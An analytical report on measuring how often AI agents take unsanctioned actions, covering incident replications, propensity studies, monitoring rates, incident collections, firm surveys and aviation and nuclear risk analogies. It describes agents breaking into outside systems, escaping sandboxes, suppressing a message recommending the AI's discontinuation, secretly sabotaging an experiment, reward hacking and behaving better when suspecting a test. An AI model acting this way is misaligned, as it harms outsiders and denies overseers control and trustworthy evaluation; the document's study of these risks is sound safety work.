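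Measuring how much each difference contributes would require running both sets of scenarios under both auditors. Mythos 5 did much worse than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in both hacking tests, so that comparison is fairly reliable. The absolute rates are not reliable, and a developer who quoted only "33%" or only "0.3%" for Mythos 5.1 would mislead readers about the model.

### Measuring the effect of circumstances

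One response is to focus on how much different circumstances change the rate, rather than on the absolute rate. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) does this with 23 models in 11 simulated environments, most of them involving office work. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees, and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, an assistant can fail to send an email that its user asked for.

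The researchers varied 12 factors independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent that pursues goals and calculates consequences. These included a stated goal, a conflict between the AI's goals and people's, a threat to replace the AI, and human review of its actions. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to act independently, the date, and the amount of irrelevant text. With about 629,000 runs, they fitted a logistic regression:

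$$P(\text{unsanctioned action})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta+c_1+\dots+c_{12})}}$$

Here $\beta$ is a baseline for each model and environment, and $c_i$ is the effect of factor $i$ at its current setting. Changing a factor multiplies the odds of an unsanctioned action by a constant. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and one of 33% to about 50%.

Comparing odds is useful when an artificial scenario has inflated the baseline. Suppose that an agent oversteps in 50% of simulated runs, and that a new instruction cuts this to 20%, which reduces the odds to a quarter of what they were. If the real rate is 1 in 1,000 and the same ratio holds, the instruction should cut it to about 1 in 4,000. This estimate assumes that the ratio holds outside the simulation, but that is a weaker assumption than that half of real runs go wrong.

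The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about acting independently. When stated goals or goal conflicts had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time, which suggests a general tendency in the models rather than something specific to one scenario. Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the behaviour, and the strategic share did not clearly rise or fall as models became more capable.

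Whether the action would achieve its purpose made little difference. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models respond more to prominent features of the story than to consequences, although the cues about effectiveness were often subtle. They did find that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict. Some of this behaviour may be harmless, because in the email scenario recent Claude models often held the email back to ask the user for clarification.

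The researchers also had to guard against what they call *circular analysis*. If someone adjusts a scenario that threatens to shut a model down until the model misbehaves, removing the threat will probably reduce the misbehaviour even if the threat had nothing to do with it, because almost any change to a scenario selected for an extreme result will make the result less extreme. To limit this, the team tested its adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. Anyone who builds a replication around one model's incident faces a similar problem when ranking models, since the scenario may suit that model's weaknesses.

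### Overstepping when a permitted route exists

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could always succeed within the rules, unlike an agent in Anthropic's exercise. The researchers, at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding a user's instructions and turned them into 286 simulated tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. Each task lists specific actions that would exceed the agent's authority. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but hasn't authorised it to post from the user's account.

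The team ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. Across the 24 combinations, the rate varied from 10.5% for one combination using GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The agent software also affected the rate, which for GPT-5.6 Sol was 13.5% in OpenAI's software and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

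Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task, so completing it was no sign of good conduct. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who investigates only harmful incidents would therefore miss many events that reveal the same propensity.

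In matched pairs, ordinary pressures made agents misbehave more often than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% versus 17.6%). This may be because developers have trained models to resist planted instructions, and a misleading note in a file doesn't look like an attack.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. After adjustment for the model, software, effort and type of work, their odds of overstepping were 40% lower. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to notice. The simulated user also always refused unauthorised proposals, while a busy person might approve them without reading. Still, this result and GPT-6 Astra's treatment of automatic replies suggest that asking is useful only if somebody gives a real answer.

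The 19.2% is an average propensity to overstep across selected difficult situations. Every task descends from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and every task pressures the agent to do so again. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. The 19.2% could also be too low for those difficult situations, because the researchers counted only the actions on each task's list, and the tasks were short. The 6,864 runs come from only 44 original cases, so they are less informative than 6,864 unrelated cases would be.

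### Do newer models behave better or recognise the test?

The main reason to doubt the improvement in newer models is evaluation awareness. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave well for that reason, and its low rate of unsanctioned actions is then weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

AISI's results partly support this objection. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers, though the question may have prompted the idea. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists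 among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

How much could awareness explain? Suppose that a model recognises a share $q$ of test runs and never oversteps in those. If $p$ is its propensity when it suspects nothing, the measured rate is

$$r=(1-q)\,p$$

For Mythos 5.1 in AISI's test, $r$ is 1 in 300. If it recognised 90% of the runs as tests, its propensity in the others would be about 3%. To match Mythos 5's propensity of 60%, it would have had to recognise more than 99% of them. On this calculation, awareness could hide much bad behaviour but probably could not account for all of the difference between the two models.

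The calculation assumes that whether Mythos 5.1 recognises a test is unrelated to whether it would otherwise attack. That may be wrong, because a convenient chance to attack an outsider is itself a clue that somebody is testing the agent. If Mythos 5.1 recognises the test only in the runs where it would otherwise attack, a much smaller share of recognised runs could produce the same result.

A model may also misbehave more often if it believes its surroundings are simulated, because it may conclude that nothing it does matters. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Souly and colleagues think this belief may have contributed to its attacks. But GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified the belief by citing errors that didn't exist. In one run, it called a 64-character string synthetic, claiming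 that it had only 63 characters.

Models sometimes say that a situation isn't real even when it is. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models raised this idea in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic. A developer therefore can't dismiss a harmful run just because the model said that nothing was real.

Models that suspect a test don't reliably behave well either. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the agent had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. It mentioned a possible evaluation in 12 runs, more than any other model, and sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show whether suspecting a test made sabotage more or less likely.

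### Do artificial scenarios exaggerate the danger?

The opposite worry is that researchers keep changing their scenarios until something goes wrong. They often do, with good reason, because a test in which nothing happens can't show what makes the behaviour more or less likely. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments and had to redesign them to produce any. Lynch and colleagues were looking for interesting failures, and they developed the laboratory scenario mainly by testing it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low rate for another model may mean only that they hadn't found a version of the scenario that would affect it, and that 20 runs are too few to rank models.

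AISI's scenarios also seem harsher than the tests that prompted them. Mythos 5 took some unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 original runs, which Anthropic discusses in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the new scenarios, the model attempted the worst step in 60% of runs.

This worry seems right for absolute rates. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in deployment. When it searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training for cases of internet access, it found the four known incidents and no others as severe. That result doesn't contradict the 82%, because the search covered a very different mix of runs, most of which probably gave the model no reason or opportunity to attack anyone. If a model acts this way 82% of the time in a circumstance that arises once in a million runs,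 the search would find fewer than one such event per million runs.

Exaggeration is less of a problem when comparing models in the same scenarios, although evaluation awareness distorts these comparisons the most. If a developer makes some allowance for awareness, it can reasonably use a replication to decide that Mythos 5 is riskier than Mythos 5.1 in a hacking exercise, but not to forecast how many incidents either model will cause next year.

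### Looking for a cause in training

If a model's propensity contributed to an incident, something in its training presumably produced that propensity. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

It began by comparing models in 12 scenarios designed to elicit biased reasoning, with five runs of each. A model graded the reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. Most earlier models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, though Mythos Preview averaged 2.4. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged under 2. Yet Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs of the hacking exercise, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6, which had reasoned with more bias. Biased reasoning alone can't explain why Mythos 5 stood out. Greater ability may have contributed, since a more capable model can get further in the exercise when acting on the same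 bad justification.

Anthropic then examined reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Mild forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on to 2.0% near the end. They should have become more common if the rewards had directly encouraged them. The most common form was breaking a rule because the tests wouldn't check it.

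Some computer-use tasks looked more suspicious. Flaws in the task sometimes made the intended solution unavailable, and the model guessed passwords, invented data or, in one case, paid with a colleague's card because "it's a sandbox anyway". Reckless or dishonest acts with this kind of excuse appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. They became rarer during training but remained more common than in most other recent models. The model was right that the websites were simulated. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulations may incline models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

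Anthropic suspects that reward hacking was the main reason models behaved differently in the sandbox test. The modified Opus 4.8 that attacked the simulated Hugging Face shows that training a model to exploit flawed tasks can have this kind of effect, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues also propose that training may favour models that believe whatever lets them finish the task, but they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect.

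The most useful evidence is the later experiment on the kind of task that Anthropic left out of the released Mythos 5's training. The released model and the version trained on a wider set of alignment tasks started from the same checkpoint partway through training, where the average bias score was about 5.2. Training on the wider set lowered the score more than twice as much as the released model's training did. This is good evidence that such tasks help, but it doesn't measure the effect of the original omission, because the experiment used more varied tasks than Anthropic had at the time.

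Unlike the other original version of Mythos 5, the released one had also been trained with rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Agents that consulted the user overstepped less often in Zhang's tests, so this change may also have contributed, and comparing the two versions can't separate the effects. Anthropic's alignment tests at the time had shown only a small decline in the released version, within the variation the company had seen between earlier training runs.

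## How often agents overstep in use

Replications estimate what an agent does once it is in a dangerous situation. Measuring how often agents overstep in practice requires counting events in runs that nobody designed to provoke them. The rates from 2026 range from 1 in 12 to 1 in 69 million, and much of that gap comes from differences in which events people counted and which runs they divided by. Most of the figures with a known denominator come from tests inside companies and institutes. Evidence from ordinary use is mainly counts of events without a known number of runs.

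### Anthropic's two scans

Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, 2026, and stopped all its hacking exercises the same day. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search turned up three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outsider's system. Opus 4.7 had attacked the same company in four separate runs, so the three incidents came from six runs:

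$$\frac{6}{141{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{23{,}500}$$

This first scan missed an incident. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and had a great many transcripts, so it had an AI agent do the search, and the agent overlooked a set of exercises that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found the January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6. Correcting the rate means adding this incident to the original 6 and the overlooked exercises to the original 141,000, so the result could be higher or lower than 1 in 23,500, depending on how many exercises were overlooked.

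Anthropic then cast a much wider net, over roughly 481 million transcripts. These included many tests unrelated to hacking, the environments in which it trains models, and the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts). A first automated stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The second scan found the same four incidents, in seven runs, and nothing else as severe:

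$$\frac{7}{481{,}000{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{69\text{ million}}$$

Both calculations are correct. Somebody deciding whether to run another hacking exercise that might be connected to the internet should use 1 in 23,500. 1 in 69 million is an estimate of how common such break-ins were across all of Anthropic's testing and training, which is useful for judging the total harm so far. It is a poor measure of the models' restraint, because the first stage found no sign of internet access in about 98% of those transcripts, and a model can't break into an outsider's system that it can't reach.

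If the wide net included everything in the first scan, we can split the wide rate into the two factors from earlier, $w$ and $p$:

$$\frac{141{,}000}{481{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{6}{141{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{3{,}400}\times\frac{1}{23{,}500}\approx\frac{1}{80\text{ million}}$$

(The result is 80 million instead of 69 million because it leaves out the seventh run.) The first factor reflects how rarely a model was in an exposed hacking exercise, and the second reflects how often it broke into something when it was in one. Anthropic could lower the overall rate to 1 in 690 million without changing its models, by adding harmless transcripts until the total was ten times as large.

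The 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed would give a third rate, about 1 in 1.3 million. This rate is harder to interpret than the other two because a web address can appear in a transcript without any connection to the internet.

Even the narrow figure is rough. Four of the six runs were of the same exercise, and counting incidents instead of runs gives a rate of 1 in 47,000, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. The 141,000 transcripts may also be the wrong denominator. One outside firm built all the exercises that led to incidents, and if most of the transcripts came from other sources, the rate in that firm's exercises was much higher.

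The count also depends on how severe an action must be to be included. In a separate review of recent internal tests, Anthropic found that models had made use of several mistakes in the set-up of their sandboxes, without compromising any outside system. A count of every unsanctioned action would probably include some of these incidents, but they aren't among the seven runs.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. That is about 8% of runs, roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's more narrowly defined rate.

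The 1,900-fold difference doesn't measure how much worse the agents in AISI's tests behaved. AISI deliberately gave agents internet access, and its hard and sometimes faulty challenge gave them a reason to look for workarounds. It also counted any action outside the scope of the test, including public messages to other agents. The most serious attempts failed, so a count limited to successful break-ins, like Anthropic's, would be much smaller.

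The 8% doesn't describe any particular model either.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% (upper limit about 7%) |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, the same propensity would have produced about 25 bad runs instead of 10. The average depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model.

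AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. Outsiders disagreed about how far to generalise, though their views are compatible. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more struck that agents from several developers had taken unauthorised routes when those looked useful. Mitchell's remark is a good reason not to apply the 8% to office work, where $w$ is presumably far smaller, while Hobbhahn is concerned that $p$ may be substantial in models from more than one company.

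Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to grouping the incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, tests at Anthropic and Meta were connected to the internet by accident, and AISI connected its tests deliberately. A single industry-wide "escape rate" would average over these three situations and be of little use to a developer.

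### What monitoring rates are rates of

Developers also publish some rates in system cards, which describe a model's testing. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's automated monitoring found that agents worked around a restriction in under 0.01% of completions and gave a subagent too many permissions in under 0.01%. Clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers each appeared in under 0.0002%.

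A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce one for every step it takes. Anthropic's research model took more than 1,200 actions before it recognised that its target was real. If exactly 0.01% of completions worked around a restriction, and these were spread evenly, the share of 1,000-step runs with at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 9.5\%$$

For ten-step runs it would be only 0.1%. So a developer can't conclude that "under 0.01% of completions" is 800 times better than AISI's 8% of runs. The true figure for long runs is probably well below 9.5%, since "under 0.01%" may mean far under, and violations tend to cluster in a few runs, as they did at AISI. But converting a rate per completion into a rate per run requires knowing how long the runs were and how much the violations clustered.

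Percentages from the same kind of document can also come from very different conditions. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, cites the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic had designed those tests so that a model couldn't solve the task without escaping, so the figure doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is at least 150 times worse than Mythos Preview. The tests are comparable with the replications, in which Mythos 5 tried to escape 59% of the time. Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of runs in one set of tests with prewritten context, according to the notes on its card.

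OpenAI published rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use in the study of ChatGPT traffic by Williams and colleagues. For example, about 35 replies in 100,000 misused the browser as a calculator. This misbehaviour is mild, but the rate has a clear numerator and denominator, and the traffic came from people who weren't trying to provoke anything.

Monitors miss cases, so the rates of detected misbehaviour in all these sources are lower bounds for the runs they cover.

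### Two dozen incidents, or tens of thousands

By mid-September 2026, OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents of its agents acting in undesirable ways, according to one person's estimate reported in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). The number was still rising as staff went through internal logs. The cases ranged from spam-like messages on websites to the attack on Hugging Face. A day later, Mills wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

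These figures don't necessarily conflict. The larger one covers more organisations. It also includes any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, including failed attempts and some tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the episodes had caused no known harm outside the companies. Someone who hears that a developer has had "24 incidents" should first ask how bad an event had to be to be counted.

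Mills adds, fairly, that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small percentage could produce tens of thousands of incidents. The rate depends heavily on the total number of runs. If there were 30,000 incidents in 300,000 runs, agents misbehaved in one run out of ten, which would suggest that they overstep routinely. If there were 30,000 in a set as large as Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, the rate was about 1 in 16,000, which would suggest that they seldom do.

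The dates are also misleading. By mid-October, OpenAI's public disclosure page listed 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). They ran from January to October 6, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one June case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. The incidents would surge in the autumn if charted by disclosure date, but peak in early summer if charted by when they happened. Neither pattern reliably shows how the agents' behavior changed, because OpenAI began looking much harder after the Hugging Face attack became public in July, and the latest incidents have had the least time to come to light.

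Outsiders found many of the cases. The research nonprofit Transluce traced attempts on government websites to agents that appeared to be OpenAI's, and another group discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a mostly defunct German wiki to share ways of cheating on tasks. Seetharaman and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and Meta found similar behaviour in their own agents after the Hugging Face attack prompted them to search. If a developer lists no incidents, its agents may be well behaved, or it may not have looked for any.

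Next year's count won't be comparable either. OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and reinforcement learning, which should increase the share of events it notices. It has also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should make dangerous situations rarer. So the count could rise even if the underlying rate falls.

### Collections of incidents

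METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. METR first collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests of the models' abilities, 24 came from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 happened during real use.

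The list has no denominator, and METR chose the cases for how interesting they were. For example, it judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but included only the most interesting ones after a quick review. Deceptive cases were more likely to make the list because they are more interesting than cases in which an agent openly does too much. METR notes that 25 of the 44 cases involved both overreach and deception, but this doesn't mean that agents are deceptive in 57% of cases of overreach.

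The list also can't be used to compare companies. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may simply have published more cases in enough detail for METR to use. The companies could also redact information, or leave the pilot without anyone outside knowing, before approving what METR published about them. The list can still illustrate the range of behaviour. Five cases involved steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, but none involved an agent effectively disabling monitoring or erasing evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. That is encouraging, but a case nobody caught couldn't have been included.

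The largest collection of incidents from ordinary use is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The researchers gathered more than 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, as screenshots or links to shared chats. They scored the posts out of nine for evidence of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer doesn't want) or related behaviour. After they dropped posts that scored below five and removed duplicates, 698 incidents remained. Some involved coding agents that got around safeguards against deleting files and destroyed people's work.

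About 1 in 260 of the posts that matched the search (698 of 183,420) contained credible evidence of scheming. This is not a rate of scheming per conversation, because the researchers searched for words associated with AI and with scheming, and people seldom post a screenshot of an agent that followed instructions.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. The comparison is a sensible check on whether people were merely paying more attention. If reports had grown only in line with discussion, that would account for a 1.7-fold rise, which leaves a further factor of about 2.9 to explain.

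Agents may have become more inclined to overstep. But the number of agents in use may also have grown, or people may have given them longer tasks and wider permissions, and any of these would produce more incidents even if agents were no more inclined to overstep. A few famous stories, such as Yue's February 2026 post about her inbox, may also have encouraged people to share their own screenshots instead of just commenting. Telling these explanations apart would require monthly figures for agent sessions and their permissions, which developers are best placed to supply.

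Still, these incidents happened to people using AI for their own purposes, so the collection is strong evidence against the view that agents overstep only in contrived tests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that links to shared chats, unlike screenshots, can't be faked. It would also take an implausible number of fakes to explain away all 698 incidents.

### Surveys of firms

The most alarming percentages come from surveys. In one, 65% of firms had seen AI agents act out of scope, and 29% reported a measurable impact (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The research firm Enterprise Management Associates conducted that survey of 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells security products. In another survey, over half of UK firms said that an agent had "gone rogue" and affected their business or customers (Cawley, 2026,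 *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*).

The 65% is a share of firms that saw at least one event, and firms run their agents many times. If every firm had the same number of runs $n$ and the same rate $r$, then

$$0.65=1-e^{-nr}\;\Rightarrow\; nr\approx1.05$$

So the average firm would have seen about one event. That would be a rate of about 1 in 950 if each firm had run its agents 1,000 times, or about 1 in 950,000 if each had run them a million times, but the survey result would be the same. If firms used their agents twice as much next year and the agents behaved the same, the figure would rise to 88%, and someone would probably report that the problem had got worse.

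Survey results also depend on wording. Employees could describe an agent as acting "out of scope" whether it edited the wrong spreadsheet or emailed customers. The two surveys probably asked about impact differently, which may explain why over half of firms reported an effect in one and only 29% in the other.

A vendor's sponsorship is a reason to want the exact questions and to know how the firms were selected, though it doesn't make the answers false. The reported figures could also be too low. In the Cequence survey, 47% of respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents, and just over 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. Those firms could easily have had events they don't know about.

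Such surveys can support only a modest claim, that a typical large firm using agents should expect to deal with an event sooner or later. For a firm planning its response, the 65% matters less than the figures on how firms would cope. Only 32% of respondents could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work.

### Which runs to compare with after one event

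Statisticians call the set of cases used to estimate a rate a *reference class*. After one unsanctioned action, a developer could use all its runs, only runs of that model, only runs of that kind of task, or only runs with the same fault in the set-up. The choice can change the estimate by a factor of millions, so the developer should choose before seeing which class gives the most convenient answer.

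A good starting point is the set of runs in which the same version of the model could have taken the action, had a comparable reason to, and would have been caught. For the PyPI incident, these are runs in which Mythos 5 had internet access and was working on a hacking exercise it couldn't easily solve within the rules. Runs in which the model quickly found the intended solution are little evidence of what it does when it can't find one.

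If the developer narrows the class too far by adding details of the incident, such as the exact target and the time of day, only one run will be left and the rate will be 100%. Each condition should therefore be one that the developer could recognise in other runs in advance, with some evidence that it affects behaviour. Reruns can provide that evidence. For example, Anthropic found that a working way to quit made a large difference to its research model's behaviour, so exercises with and without one should be in separate classes.

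The narrow class often contains too few real runs to give a usable rate. Replications can help, though they tend to overstate the rate. Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of Anthropic's simulated exercises, and a developer might reasonably treat that as a high estimate of $p$ for this class. The 82% figure is much more relevant to whether Mythos 5 should work on another such exercise than 1 in 23,500, which averages over several models and many exercises that they could solve.

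To forecast for a whole deployment, the developer also has to multiply the narrow rate by how often the circumstance will arise from now on. If Anthropic reliably cuts off the internet in its exercises, the expected number of break-ins falls towards zero, even though the model's propensity hasn't changed. Runs from before and after such a fix shouldn't go into one average.

These test figures don't necessarily apply to customers' use. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its released products have additional safeguards. This seems right for break-ins but less convincing for overstepping in general, since Mythos 5 also tried to leave its sandbox in simulated software and data tasks unrelated to hacking.

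In Yue's case, the right class is sessions in which the agent could delete mail, the instruction to wait existed only in the chat, and the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Few if any of her trouble-free sessions on the small test inbox meet all three conditions, and most other people's uneventful sessions with OpenClaw probably don't either. Nobody has published a count of the sessions that do. Until somebody does, the 30 deletions in 100 simulated sessions are a better guide to the risk for someone with a large inbox than any rate across all users, although the simulations may not have used the model Yue was running.

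## How other industries act on a single serious event

A developer usually has to respond to an unsanctioned action before it can reliably estimate how often such actions occur. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants, medicines and driverless cars often face the same problem and have more experience with it.

### The 737 MAX forecast

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a binding safety order, called an airworthiness directive, on how pilots should respond to such a malfunction. The FAA then completed an estimate on December 3 of how many more of the aircraft would crash if nobody fixed the design, according to FlightGlobal.

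The estimate was 15.4 fatal accidents, based on an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a service life of about 45 years, as reported in Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). Broadly, an estimate of this kind multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{fatal accidents}=\text{flights}\times P(\text{malfunction on a flight})\times P(\text{crew fails to recover})$$

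The size and life of the fleet determine how much it will fly. One crash is weak evidence of how often the malfunction will occur, because any rate based on one event is very uncertain. How often crews will fail to recover is a judgement about people. The FAA concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If the same figure went into the forecast, the FAA was expecting about 1,540 malfunctions. With that many malfunctions, it would have predicted 154 crashes if it had assumed that one crew in ten would fail.

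The 737 MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On March 10, 2019, one operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision to keep the plane in service, saying the agency had relied on an emergency directive, Aerospace America reported.

The forecast can be checked against what happened, though a bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad. The forecast average of 15.4 crashes in 45 years is one every 2.9 years, or a 9% chance of a crash in the 97 days between the analysis and the second accident. But that average is for the full future fleet, and airlines had fewer than 400 of the aircraft at the time. Adjusting for this lowers the chance to around 1%, even without counting any reduction in risk from the directive. So either the FAA was very unlucky or its forecast was much too low.

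A simpler estimate, based on the crash record, would have shown a higher risk. The 737 MAX had entered service in May 2017 and had crashed once in about 17 months. At that rate, the chance of another crash within 97 days was about 17%, and the fleet was growing. This estimate is also rough because it rests on one event, but the large gap between the model and the record should have made the FAA doubt its assumptions, especially that surprised pilots would nearly always diagnose the fault in seconds. The lifetime total was also the wrong number for deciding whether to keep the planes flying, because that decision depended on the risk during the months before the fix was ready.

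Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee investigating the crashes, asked why the FAA hadn't grounded the aircraft once it had the analysis. He added that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents. His question is a good one, but the comparison is weaker than it sounds because a larger fleet will have more predicted crashes at the same rate per flight.

Neither the FAA nor Boeing published the forecast at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*, so airlines couldn't challenge the assumption about their own pilots. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after finding similarities between the two crashes, according to a newspaper report cited by the House Transportation Committee (2020). A National Academies of Sciences expert panel later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's method. The agency declined to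 discuss the 2018 analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

A developer who adds a warning to an agent's instructions after an incident relies on a similar assumption, but can test it easily. Anthropic tested a reminder about scope in the PyPI reruns, and its effect faded within a few turns.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

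The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs an Accident Sequence Precursor programme that analyses events that caused no serious harm. It calculates the probability that such an event would have led to reactor core damage, given what had already gone wrong. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to a 1978 review that called for more use of operating data, and to the inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident.

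An event with a core damage probability of at least $10^{-6}$, or one in a million, is normally a *precursor*. At $10^{-4}$ it is an important precursor, and at $10^{-3}$ a significant one, which the NRC includes in its annual reports to Congress. If a safety system was broken but was not needed, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The most recent significant precursor on the programme's 2024 list, at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, was of this kind. It involved a damaged reactor vessel head and other faults, which together raised the probability by $6\times10^{-3}$.

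The calculation follows the "Failure Memory Approach" described in NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). Analysts count everything that failed during the event as failed. They give everything that worked, or wasn't needed, its normal probability of failing, so good luck during the event doesn't lower the estimated risk.

*Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021) applied this to a storm at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on August 10, 2020. Winds that probably peaked near 130 miles per hour damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically, and two emergency diesel generators powered its safety systems for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling-water supply, but operators bypassed it and the generator kept running. The core was undamaged, and inspectors found no more than minor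 violations.

In the plant's risk model, Hunter set the loss of outside power as certain and the strainer as clogged. He treated power as unrecoverable for the first 12 hours and recorded that a fire pump was under maintenance. The generators had worked during the event, but in the model they could still fail. In the most likely path to core damage, both generators and two systems that pump water into the reactor fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes. This path contributed about 35% of the total probability of core damage, which was $8\times10^{-4}$, or 1 in 1,250. According to the NRC, the event was the first precursor above $10^{-4}$ since 2012.

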